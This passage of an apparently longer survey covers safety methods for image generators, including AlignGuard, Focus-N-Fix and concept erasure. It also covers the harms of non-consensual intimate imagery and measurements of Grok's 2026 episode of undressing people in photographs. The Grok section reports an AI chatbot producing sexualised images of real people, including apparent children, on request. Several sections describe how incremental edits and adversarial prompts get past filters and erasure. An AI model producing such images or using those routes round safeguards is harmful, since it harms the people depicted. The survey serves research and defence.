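Even so, a reward model can give lower scores to some harmful content without safety training of its own. The clean models in Duan's tests scored the bloodier accident picture higher in only 26% and 8% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Duan's team attributes this to the safety-aligned networks the reward models are built on, though annotators' distaste for gore could also explain it.

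In the same tests, for prompts about attractive people, the two clean models gave the higher score to the picture showing black skin in 44% and 35% of pairs. The second figure is well below half, although Duan and colleagues treat values like these as roughly neutral. Training on such a score could make Black people rarer in those pictures. The paired images may also have differed in other ways, so these figures may not reflect racial bias alone.

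These figures describe reward models, not what a generator does after ordinary preference training. They also say nothing about sexual images of real people.

### AlignGuard: training on safer and less safe pairs

*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied direct preference training to safety, using pairs of images that differ mainly in whether they are harmful. A language model wrote prompts for 723 harmful concepts in seven categories, including hate, violence and sexual content, and then rewrote each prompt to remove the harmful part. The image generator made a picture from each version. The dataset, CoProV2, has 23,690 pairs, of which 15,690 were for training. Lamba and colleagues list its feedback as human or curated comparisons, but the process was automatic and relied on the assumption that the safe picture is always the better one.

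The training loss uses each pair twice. With $x_s$ and $c_s$ for the safe image and prompt, and $x_u$ and $c_u$ for the unsafe ones, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x_s \succ x_u \mid c_u) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x_s \succ x_u \mid c_s)$$

The first term teaches the model to answer an unsafe prompt with a similar but harmless picture. The second keeps it following safe prompts.

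The team trained a separate LoRA "expert" for each category and then merged all seven, which let the finished model run at its normal speed. For each neuron, the merging procedure checks which expert responds most strongly to each of 100 unsafe prompts and keeps the parameters of the expert that does so most often.

The comparison used Stable Diffusion 1.5, and two classifiers labeled each picture as safe or unsafe. The baselines were Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers sampling away from unsafe content, and two concept-erasure methods, ESD-u and UCE. I2P and Unsafe Diffusion are sets of human-written prompts. FID compares generated pictures with real ones, and lower is better.

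| Method | Unsafe on CoProV2 | Unsafe on I2P | Unsafe on Unsafe Diffusion | FID on safe captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 51% | 36% | 52% | 69.8 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 27% | 19% | 30% | 71.5 |
| ESD-u | 22% | 25% | 21% | 73.0 |
| UCE | 33% | 30% | 38% | 72.0 |
| AlignGuard | 7% | 11% | 16% | 71.0 |

The paper's text gives AlignGuard's I2P result as 8%, but its table lists 11%. The 8% is the result for the larger SDXL model. Four sets of adversarial prompts produced unsafe images 43% to 67% of the time without safety training and 7% to 12% of the time with AlignGuard.

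These improvements are large and carry over to prompts unlike those used in training. The comparison somewhat favours AlignGuard because it learned from thousands of full prompts and images, while the baselines received only the seven category names. They had failed when given all 723 concepts. The classifiers also flagged about 6% of images generated from ordinary photo captions, so some of the remaining 7% may be false alarms.

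The reason for using separate experts is less clear than the final result. The hate expert reduced unsafe sexual pictures to 11%, while the sexual-content expert only reduced them to 16%, so the experts weren't always best at their own categories. The merged model still did better than any of them. It also beat a single LoRA trained on everything. The paper reports an average of 16% for that LoRA, but this must be wrong, because its seven category figures run from 16% to 22% and average about 20%.

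### Focus-N-Fix: changing only the offending region

Safety training can also damage parts of a picture that had nothing wrong with them. Xing, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Focus-N-Fix*, tried to limit this. Their method generates one picture with the original model and another with the model in training, using the same prompt and the same starting noise. A classifier marks the offending region in the original picture, and training maximises

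$$r(\hat x, c) - \lambda\,\big\lVert (1-M)\odot(\hat x_0 - \hat x)\big\rVert$$

Here $\hat x_0$ is the original picture, $\hat x$ is the new one, and the mask $M$ is 1 inside the marked region and 0 elsewhere. The reward $r$ encourages a safer picture, and the second term penalises changes outside the region. Training updates a LoRA using the DRaFT method. The finished model doesn't need the mask or the classifier.

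The team trained on 50,000 neutral prompts that tend to elicit sexualised pictures. It collected separate prompts for evaluation, such as a request for a statue of a mermaid. Eleven people compared each method's pictures with those of the original model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, on 100 of these evaluation prompts, chosen because that model's pictures were too sexual. A picture counted as better or worse only if the votes differed by a clear margin.

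| Method | Safety better | Safety worse | Worse prompt match or more visual defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 63% | 8% | 41% |
| Reward guidance | 48% | 3% | 42% |
| Reward guidance with a region limit | 51% | 6% | 27% |
| DRaFT | 59% | 11% | 52% |
| Focus-N-Fix | 69% | 1% | 26% |

Restricting the changes clearly helped, and the comparison with DRaFT isolates that effect well. But about a quarter of the pictures got worse in some other respect, which is more than the paper's phrase "little or no degradation" suggests. By the voters' standard, the picture was also no safer for 31 of the 100 prompts. A picture counted as "better" if it was less sexualised than before, so it could still be unacceptable.

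Focus-N-Fix protects people from getting a sexualised picture when they ask for something innocent, while AlignGuard also tests prompts that ask for harmful images.

### A limit, or one more preference?

Both methods aim to increase safety, but they don't set the hard limit that Lamba and colleagues say some content needs. A generator that makes one harmful image in every 10,000 still makes 1,000 in ten million. If those are sexual images of real people, better images for everyone else don't reduce the harm to the people shown.

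The difference also appears in the mathematics. Suppose a developer subtracts a penalty of 2 from the reward of every unsafe image, with $\beta = 0.2$. In the ideal solution, such an image becomes about 22,000 times rarer relative to a safe one that is otherwise equal. But if its beauty earns it an extra point, the factor falls to 148. Treating safety as a limit rules out that exchange:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{quality}}] \quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\text{unsafe}) \le \varepsilon$$

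With the rate of harm limited to $\varepsilon$, more beautiful images can no longer make up for more harmful ones, but someone still has to choose $\varepsilon$ and decide what counts as unsafe. Deciding what is unsafe is easier for sexual images of children than for violence, because a battle painting and a glorified murder may contain similar amounts of blood.

One reason to train for several objectives together is that training for safety alone can make a model less useful. A model that returned a blank picture for every request would be safe but useless. Runtao Liu's team tried a milder version, training the model to return a black image only for unsafe prompts. The result was worse on both safety and image quality, with 21% of pictures for unsafe prompts still unsafe and FID on harmless captions rising to 85. DRaFT's safety training also spoiled many pictures in other ways. Lamba and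 colleagues warn that training for one goal and then the next can undo the first. A safety classifier is also an imperfect reward, so a generator trained on it alone could learn to make harmful pictures that the classifier misses.

These are good reasons to include quality and prompt-following in safety training, but they don't justify letting a gain in either make up for a harmful image. A developer can train on all the objectives together and still refuse to release any version whose failure rate exceeds a fixed limit.

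Checking such a limit takes far more testing than these experiments included. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 times, a tester needs about 30,000 independent attempts with no failures. The human evaluation of Focus-N-Fix's safety training used 100 prompts.

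## How are image generators used to make intimate images without consent?

Researchers tested AlignGuard and Focus-N-Fix with text prompts, not photographs of real people. When someone uploads a photograph to have it sexualised, the person harmed is the one in it, who often doesn't know about the request.

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude depictions of a real person made or shared without their consent. It includes leaked photographs as well as generated pictures. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) also counts threats to make or share such pictures, which people use for extortion. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual material that depicts a child. A sexual picture of a real child is both, but the distinction matters for safeguards. A child can't consent, whereas an adult may have, and the picture doesn't show whether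 they did.

### Harm to the people shown

Some of the most detailed evidence on harm predates today's generators. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites a 2021 study that interviewed 75 people about image-based sexual abuse. Besides immediate distress, the harms included broken relationships, isolation and a sense of existential threat.

Victims of fake intimate images suffer distress, damaged reputations and financial costs even when viewers know the images are fake. Ding and Suresh (2025) point out in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* that many tools produce pictures that look fake, and some even stamp "FAKE" on them. In one study they cite, people judged sexual deepfakes to be just as wrong when they were labelled as fictional. Watermarks and labels can help against political deepfakes, where the harm comes from deception, but they do much less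 for someone depicted in a fake nude.

Fear of being targeted also changes how other people behave. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian describe women withdrawing from online spaces, and schools in Australia and South Korea letting students remove their photographs from the yearbook. They cite a 2026 report that AI-generated non-consensual intimate images had affected nearly 90 schools and 600 students worldwide. That is probably an undercount, since many victims are unwilling to report abuse.

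AI-generated child abuse videos increased more than 260-fold in 2025, according to a figure from the Internet Watch Foundation cited in Newswav's *AI nudification tools set to be banned within EU*. The foundation is a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet. The starting number may have been very small, so the figure is better evidence of rapid growth than of scale.

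### Grok in January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. Users can call on it in public threads. After xAI added image editing in December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress or sexualise people in photographs. Grok created each picture and published it in a public reply.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok generated in that period, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised. A separate review by The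 New York Times (2026) looked only for sexualised images of women and estimated that there were at least 1.8 million, or 41% of posts.

With 20,000 images, the sampling error in the 65% figure is less than one percentage point. The larger uncertainties are what the software counted as sexualised and whether the people shown had consented.

CCDH also estimated that 23,000 of the images sexualised children. This estimate is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. It counts sexualised images of people who looked like children, which may not all meet a legal definition of CSAM. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, treats the estimate as a minimum and all the images as CSAM, writing of "at least" 23,000 CSAM images.

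X first warned that users who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January, X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian note that journalists found free users could still edit images on Grok's own website and app. On 14 January, X announced technical restrictions meant to stop users editing images to put real people in revealing clothing, but Engadget reported that the app was still undressing real people in images afterwards.

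Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, and was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation in October (Ofcom, 2026). In December, Vergnolle still described the Commission's case as a test of whether the EU can enforce its law. So far, journalists, a non-profit and academics have produced the detailed counts.

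### Measuring abuse after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues provide the most careful measurement. They first requested data from X through the Digital Services Act's access route for researchers, but X refused. They then used ten accounts to visit the page of Grok's public replies at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026. They acknowledge that this probably broke X's rules. They collected 2,039,067 conversations, of which 51,477 contained a Grok-generated image, and could still retrieve the images for 50,041 of those.

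Qwen3.5, a vision-language model, flagged 2,643 of these conversations as ones in which the user asked for NCII and Grok complied. One member of the team then reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed conversations, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding these leaves 1,469, or 2.94%.

The range from 2.94% to 3.05% therefore reflects one question about consent, not a margin of error, and the real uncertainty is wider. A user who refers to someone else in a request may have that person's consent, and a user who claims to be the person in the photograph may be lying. The 1,436 conversations with missing images may also have included more abuse than the rest, since X or the users may have deleted the worst pictures. If all of them had contained NCII, the share would have been 5.8%.

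To check the model, three people independently labelled 200 conversations, half of which the model had flagged. Their agreement was substantial, with a kappa of about 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They disagreed about whether some pictures showed a real person and whether some edits were intimate. Measured against their majority vote, the model flagged over 98% of the real cases but also many harmless ones. The later review rejected 42% of the flagged conversations.

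Fontana and colleagues are too optimistic in concluding that the model probably missed few cases, because flagged conversations made up half of the test sample but only about 5% of the full dataset. If even 1% of the 47,398 unflagged conversations were real cases, the model missed about 470, and the true share would be about 4%.

The three counts measure different things.

| | CCDH | The New York Times | Fontana and colleagues |
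|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 9 January | Nine days | 19 February to 27 March |
| What counts | Sexualised images of men, women or children | Posts with sexualised images of women | Conversations in which a user asked for NCII and Grok produced it |
| Result | 65% | At least 41% | 2.94% to 3.05% |

Fontana and colleagues have no data from before January and say they can't tell whether the abuse rose or fell, so the table's figures of 65% and 3% shouldn't be read as a decline. The restrictions may well have reduced the abuse, but it continued, with confirmed cases throughout the five weeks, usually in a low single-digit percentage of each day's image conversations and once in more than 6%. The study covers only public conversations, not private use, later resharing or the victims' experiences.

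Most confirmed conversations (85.9%) targeted one person. The model labeled 80.9% of all target entries as feminine-presenting, and a human check found it 99.5% accurate on this label. It also classed 25.1% of targets as content creators, 23.9% as celebrities and 22.7% as private individuals. These shares are much less reliable, because the model assigned the right public role only 52% of the time, and the human annotators often disagreed about it too. Fontana and colleagues consider the 22.7% conservative, since some people in other categories may be private individuals. But the model could also have counted some small content creators as private. We can still safely conclude that people without any fame were a substantial share of the targets.

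The requests came from 839 users, 4.2% of those who asked Grok for an image. The 170 users with more than one confirmed case accounted for 56.2% of the confirmed cases, and the nine most active users accounted for about a fifth. Suspending repeat offenders would therefore remove much of the abuse, but not the 44% of cases that came from the 669 users with one case each.

### Tools built to undress people

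Unlike Grok, a general-purpose product that people misused, some software exists only to produce NCII. Ding and Suresh identified nearly 200 "nudifying" programs that let people without technical skills make such images within minutes. Many build on open-source face-swapping models, including generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator. Making diffusion models safer doesn't address programs that use these older models. One early program couldn't generate nude images of men because its developers had trained it only on pictures of women.

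Newer tools use more powerful models. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian mention almost 35,000 downloadable variants of open-weight models adapted to make deepfakes, most of them sexual. But they know of no study that traces nudifying services to the models behind them, so nobody can say how many of these services run on diffusion models.

One paper maps eleven kinds of technology that support this abuse, from training datasets to search engines and payment processors. Many belong to ordinary companies. An audit of 85 nudifying websites found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of them, and that 53 let users sign in with a Google account. Another investigation found 55 apps in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's that could edit images of women to show them nude or in minimal clothing. People had downloaded these apps 705 million times, and the apps had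 earned $117 million. The download count doesn't measure abuse, because some of the apps may have other uses and many users may never have used them to create such images. Google and Apple removed dozens of the apps after press coverage.

*It Takes a Forum* (2026) studies online communities that make intimate images of people without their consent, and finds that they rely on outside services to host models and guides. It concludes that companies can disrupt these communities, but that one company acting alone isn't enough.

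### What photo editing means for safeguards

The Grok cases look different from the single text prompts used in most safety tests. The most common requests were to make clothing more revealing (60.4% of confirmed conversations), change it to a sexualised outfit (54.1%), or remove it or expose more skin (42.2%). Other requests were to change the person's body or pose, or the scene. Three quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of change.

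Fontana and colleagues describe this as incremental editing. They found that people combined several kinds of edit, but their figures don't show how many did so over successive requests, because one message can ask for several changes. Either way, each change may look innocent by itself. A clothing shop might reasonably ask to see a model in another outfit, but the same words are abusive when applied to a photograph of a classmate. A filter that reads only the text of the prompt can't distinguish the two cases.

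An image filter that looks for nudity can miss pictures that sexualise someone without showing any. If it examines only the latest picture, it also can't tell how much that picture differs from the original photograph. Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the source photograph, the request, any reference pictures and the result together before publishing anything. For a series of edits, that means comparing the result with the first photograph as well as the previous version.

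Removing celebrities from a model wouldn't solve the problem either, because an uploaded photograph supplies the face.

Abuse is even harder to prevent with dedicated nudifying tools. Ding and Suresh observe that keyword blocking and tests with adversarial prompts assume that the user types a prompt, while many of these tools ask only for a photograph. These methods also assume that the developer wants to prevent abuse, but developers of nudifying tools sell the means to commit it.

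Methods that work against CSAM may not work for intimate images of adults. Investigators have databases of known child abuse images, and developers can check training data against them. No similar database can show whether an adult consented, since the same picture may be lawful when its subject asked for it and abusive when a former partner did. A general-purpose service could refuse all sexual edits of real people, which would avoid having to determine consent but would also block some consensual uses.

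### The EU ban

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, under two conditions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the prohibitions to Article 5. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados, gives the starting date.

Point (ba) covers realistic images, videos and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Point (bb) covers CSAM. Under paragraph 1a, a company may not put a system on the market if either of these applies:

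1. Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
2. Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The first test covers nudifying services directly. The second is aimed at general-purpose products and applies only when both of its parts hold, so a generator that can produce NCII remains legal if its safeguards are adequate. According to the regulation's introductory recitals, adequate measures match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, but the recitals set no maximum failure rate. Their examples range from cleaning training data to filtering outputs and detecting abuse, and cover most of the points where a developer can control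 a diffusion model.

Fontana and colleagues' results suggest how a regulator might apply the second test. If a system produced NCII throughout five weeks of sampling, after widespread publicity, it would be hard to call that outcome unforeseeable. The regulator would have to assess separately whether the safeguards were adequate. The ban didn't apply in March.

The ban also leaves out much of the abuse, because its recitals exclude realistic, partly nude pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexually explicit activity. It therefore probably does not cover a picture edited to put a colleague in a bikini without her consent, although such edits helped cause the scandal. An unknown share of the 1,526 Grok cases would fall outside the ban for the same reason.

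The AI Act prohibits using a system only when a "deployer" uses it to make such material. People acting in a purely personal capacity don't count as deployers, so most individual abusers are left to national criminal law. For CSAM, the recitals allow legitimate testing of whether a system complies, where national law provides a defence. Without such an exception, a developer could break the law by checking its own safeguards.

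### US and UK law

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are authentic or computer-generated. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid report, a rule the Federal Trade Commission enforces.

A deadline for removing reported images could make a real difference. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers reported deepfake nudes on X, some as non-consensual nudity and others as copyright violations. X quickly removed the images reported as copyright violations, but after three weeks it had removed none of the others. Still, a takedown system only works after an image is published, and the victim has to find and report it.

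Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian read 63 laws from 44 states and found that only five explicitly address technology companies or tools. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the developer of a generator used to make intimate images without consent if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. Minnesota went further in May 2026 with a law that forbids website and app owners from letting users nudify pictures.

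In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that users encounter illegal content. Sharing an intimate picture without consent is an offence in England and Wales, even if the picture only appears to show the person. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it an offence to create such a picture of an adult without consent, or to request one. British law therefore covers fakes that nobody has published, which the Take It Down Act generally doesn't. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images from spreading.

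### Did the US law reduce activity?

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines what happened on three forums in 2025. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April, and a week later one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes shut down after losing a service provider. Because the two events were so close together, the study treats them as one.

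For each forum, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of ordinary pornography categories that had followed the same trend as the deepfake category before the events. It estimates what would have happened in the deepfake category without the events. If it predicts 1,000 posts in a week and 1,200 appear, the estimated effect is 200 extra posts.

Activity didn't fall. On the first forum, the deepfake section averaged 737 more posts a week than predicted and 111 more newly active contributors. On the second, posts tagged as AI-generated exceeded the prediction by 103 a week, while two related categories showed no significant change. The third is an anonymous imageboard where people ask others to make or find sexual images, and its request section had about 3,294 more posts a week than predicted. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts there, 86.1% asked for synthetic non-consensual intimate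 images, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro write that the events caused increases on the second and third forums, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that activity didn't fall. AI tools were improving throughout the period, which could have increased AI-generated posts without affecting ordinary pornography. The synthetic control can't separate that trend from the effect of the law. On the first forum, activity began to exceed the prediction in March, before the House vote. The imageboard had been offline for much of April, and its comparison included so few categories that the lowest possible p-value was 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

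Some users were clearly keeping track of the law. *It Takes a Forum* quotes one who wrote in August 2025 that AI pornography of celebrities was still legal in Britain. Sharing it was in fact illegal, but his comment suggests that he expected no consequences. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that the three forums were taking material down. Their data end in September 2025, more than seven months before US platforms had to remove reported images within 48 hours, so the study tests the effect of announcing the US law much more than the effect of enforcing it.

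## How can a harmful concept be removed from a model?

Laws against these images leave developers to work out how to prevent them. The most direct approach is to make a model unable to depict the forbidden concept. Developers can keep the concept out of the training data, erase it from the trained weights, or steer each image away from it during sampling.

### Filtering the training data

To filter training data, a developer uses a detector to check each image, its caption or both for the unwanted concept, then discards the flagged examples before training. Stable Diffusion 2 was trained on data that excluded the images scoring highest for sexual content, but later research found that it could still produce sexually explicit pictures.

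Detectors miss some images, and a model can also combine concepts from different training images. A model trained on photographs of cats and paintings by Van Gogh can produce a cat in his style even if its training data included no such painting. Removing known abuse images therefore isn't enough to prevent CSAM, because a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may combine the two. Thorn, a child-safety organisation, recommends removing children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta have pledged to follow its recommendations.

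In December 2025, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, published the first test of whether removing children works. They define protection through a game between a developer and an adversary, who wins by getting the forbidden kind of image. If each attempt succeeds with probability $r$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-r)^n$. Let $Q$ be the number of attempts that brings this chance to 95%. A model is protected against a given adversary if

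$$t_{\text{adapt}} + t_{\text{image}}\times Q \;\ge\; t_{\max}$$

Here $t_{\text{adapt}}$ is the time the adversary spends modifying the model, $t_{\text{image}}$ is the time to make and check one image, and $t_{\max}$ is a limit the developer chooses, such as 20 years.

This is a demanding standard. If one attempt in a million succeeded and each took a second, the adversary would need about three million attempts, or 35 days. For the removal to last 20 years, only about one attempt in 200 million could succeed. Even then, the definition covers only the adversary the developer had in mind, since nobody can test every possible prompt.

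Researchers compared more than 20 ways of detecting children on two sets of labelled images. The best one found 93.9% of the images that showed a child. At that rate, filtering a dataset of two billion images, 7% of them showing children, would leave about 8.5 million images of children in the dataset. The detector also wrongly flagged 35% of the images without children, so a developer who used it would lose a lot of harmless material.

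To measure how filtering affects a generator, the researchers trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. They couldn't ethically or legally test for CSAM itself, so they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. The filter removed images of children but left glasses in the data, and human raters judged whether the models could still generate a child wearing glasses.

Filtering made the stand-in concept harder to produce, but Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters give limited protection when a company keeps the weights private and none when anyone can download them. This is partly because further training can add a concept even to a model trained without it. Filtering also damaged related concepts. On one of the two datasets, the filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because removing images of children also removed most photographs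 of playgrounds.

Glasses are an imperfect stand-in because people of every age wear them in ordinary photographs, which may make glasses unusually easy to combine with children. The models were also small and trained on at most 34 million images. The team expects filtering to protect larger models less, because the filter would miss more images, but it didn't test any. It also didn't test removing both children and sexual content, which would leave less to combine.

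For one version of GLIDE, the early generator mentioned above, the filtering went further and removed all pictures of people from the training data. Attempts to make that version draw people failed, but few customers would want a generator that can't draw them.

### Training a model to avoid a concept

Training from scratch is too expensive to repeat for every new concept, so most research on erasure edits a finished model. ESD (short for Erased Stable Diffusion), published in 2023, is the standard example. Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, describe how it works. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise twice, once with the unwanted concept $c$ as the prompt and once with an empty prompt. ESD then combines the two predictions into a target:

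$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(z_t,\varnothing,t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(z_t,\varnothing,t)\big]$$

This is the guidance formula with its sign reversed, so the target is shifted from the empty-prompt prediction away from the concept. If the frozen model predicts 0.2 for an empty prompt and 0.3 for the concept, and the strength $\eta$ is 1, the target is 0.1. The model being trained learns to predict 0.1 instead of 0.3 when prompted with the concept.

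Ordinary guidance then amplifies the change. With a guidance scale of 7.5, the original predictions give 0.95. After erasure, the result is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.55, so a prompt that names the concept now pushes the image away from it.

Other methods choose a safe substitute instead of an opposite. For example, they train the model to respond to "cat" as the frozen copy responds to "dog". The developer then knows roughly what will replace the concept, but has to pick a sensible substitute.

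Published results for ESD vary too widely to judge it by a single figure. On I2P, a set of human-written prompts, the AlignGuard paper reported that ESD reduced the share of unsafe images from 36% to 25%. *When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found almost no effect, from 42.2% to 42.0%, while *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists a fall from 35.6% to 12.2%. ESD has several versions that change different layers, and its results also depend on which words describe the concept, so the teams may in effect have tested different methods. A new method can look much better than ESD simply because it was compared with a weak version.

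### Editing the attention layers directly

Unified concept editing, or UCE, skips the training. It changes the cross-attention layers, the part of the denoising network where the prompt influences the image. In these layers, fixed matrices convert the encoding of each word into the numbers that the network uses. UCE looks for a new matrix $W$ that gives the erased words new outputs and leaves a list of other words as they were:

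$$\min_W\; \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{erase}} \lVert Wc_i - v_i^*\rVert^2 \;+ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{keep}} \lVert Wc_j - W_{\text{old}}\,c_j\rVert^2$$

The $c$'s are word encodings, and $v_i^*$ is the original matrix's output for a safe substitute. Because the problem contains only squares of linear terms, linear algebra gives the exact solution in one calculation. Grebe's team ran UCE on the FLUX generator in 12 seconds, while ESD took 32 minutes.

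The edit affects related words because the matrix applies the same linear map to every encoding. If two encodings have length 1 and an overlap of 0.8, the smallest edit that changes the output for the first word makes 80% of that change to the output for the second. Putting the second word on the "keep" list can prevent this, but nobody can list every word or phrase people might use.

UCE works best on concepts with a clear name. On FLUX, it removed Albert Einstein and Angela Merkel from all 100 test pictures of each. Nudity was much harder to remove, because a prompt can produce a sexual picture without using any particular word. For plain nude prompts, a detector found nudity in 77 of 100 pictures from the original model and 73 of 100 after UCE. Grebe and colleagues write that UCE suppressed explicit content in 27 of the 100 pictures, but the detector had found none in 23 of the original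 model's pictures.

### Erasing many concepts at once

A company may need to remove hundreds of people or characters from a model, and separate edits can interfere with one another. MACE (mass concept erasure), a 2024 method, trains a small LoRA for each concept and combines the LoRAs. It also edits the attention layers directly, because the text encoder spreads a word's meaning across the whole prompt. In a prompt for a portrait of a famous actor, the encoding of "portrait" also carries some information about the actor, which remains if only the name is changed.

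*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) credits MACE with scaling to hundreds of concepts, although MACE's own experiments stopped at 100. In Zheng's comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4, MACE reduced the share of unsafe pictures on I2P's sexual prompts from 34.7% to 7.1%, slightly better than UCE's 8.2%. However, MACE's pictures matched harmless prompts less well. The CLIP score, which measures this match, fell from 31.0 to 28.8 with MACE but only to 30.9 with UCE.

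HiRM, a method from Lee's team, edits the text encoder instead of the denoising network. Earlier research had traced visual attributes to the encoder's first block, but editing that block directly involves a steep trade-off between removing a concept and following the prompt. One such method reduced nudity on I2P prompts from 24.8% to 7.1% of pictures. A stronger variant reached 0.75%, but its CLIP score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.310 to 0.187, so the pictures had largely stopped following their prompts. HiRM also changes the first block's weights, but it chooses the changes based on the output of the last block, which represents the prompt's full meaning. A developer can then reuse the edited encoder in other generators, including FLUX, although FLUX also reads prompts with a second encoder, T5, which the edit leaves unchanged.

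### Adversarially trained erasure

The methods so far train on a limited set of descriptions, so a concept can reappear when someone describes it differently. Adversarially trained erasure searches for inputs that still produce the concept, then trains the model to resist them as well. In outline, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\Big[\max_{c'}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}}(\theta,c') + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(\theta)\Big]$$

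The inner maximum is a search for the input $c'$ on which erasure works worst. The second term protects the concepts that are not being removed, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that term.

Several methods use this idea in different parts of the model. RECE alternates between finding leftover traces of the concept and removing them with quick edits like UCE's. AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder. STEREO first collects strong adversarial prompts, then fine-tunes once against all of them.

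The main drawback of these methods is that they damage harmless concepts. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) erased ten kinds of object and three artists' styles, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. After erasure with UCE, a classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 75% of the pictures that should have shown them, compared with 72% after RECE and 53% after STEREO. In Zheng's comparison, AdvUnlearn reduced the share of unsafe pictures on the sexual prompts to 1.7%, but like MACE it lowered the CLIP score by about two points.

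### Steering during sampling

Developers can also leave the weights alone. Safe Latent Diffusion, one of the baselines in AlignGuard's tests, adds a safety term to guidance. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write it as

$$\tilde\epsilon_{\text{safe}} = \tilde\epsilon - \gamma\odot\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,h,t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)\big]$$

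Here $\tilde\epsilon$ is the usual guided prediction and $h$ is a text that describes unsafe content. The strength $\gamma$ can differ for each number in the array and is zero where the image isn't moving towards the unsafe text. For example, suppose the guided value is 0.95, the unsafe text gives 0.26, the empty prompt gives 0.20 and $\gamma$ is 5. The sampler then uses 0.95 − 5 × (0.26 − 0.20) = 0.65. The method needs one more network prediction per step, so each image takes longer.

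SAFREE works on the encoded prompt instead. It first checks whether the prompt is close in meaning to a list of harmful concepts. If so, it removes the part of the encoding that points in the harmful direction:

$$p_{\text{safe}} = (I - P_h)\,p$$

The matrix $P_h$ picks out the harmful part of a prompt's encoding, which SAFREE removes. If the encoding were (3, 4) and the harmful direction were the first axis, SAFREE would keep (0, 4). The rest of the prompt keeps its meaning only if that meaning lies mostly in other directions.

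Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Semantic Surgery* that correcting individual words can fail because the encoder spreads meaning across the prompt. Their method estimates how strongly the unwanted concept is present and subtracts a matching amount from the encoding of the whole prompt. In *GrOCE*, Han, Ge and colleagues (2025) instead delete words from the prompt before sending it to the generator. Their method builds a network of related concepts, so that removing "bear" also removes "grizzly".

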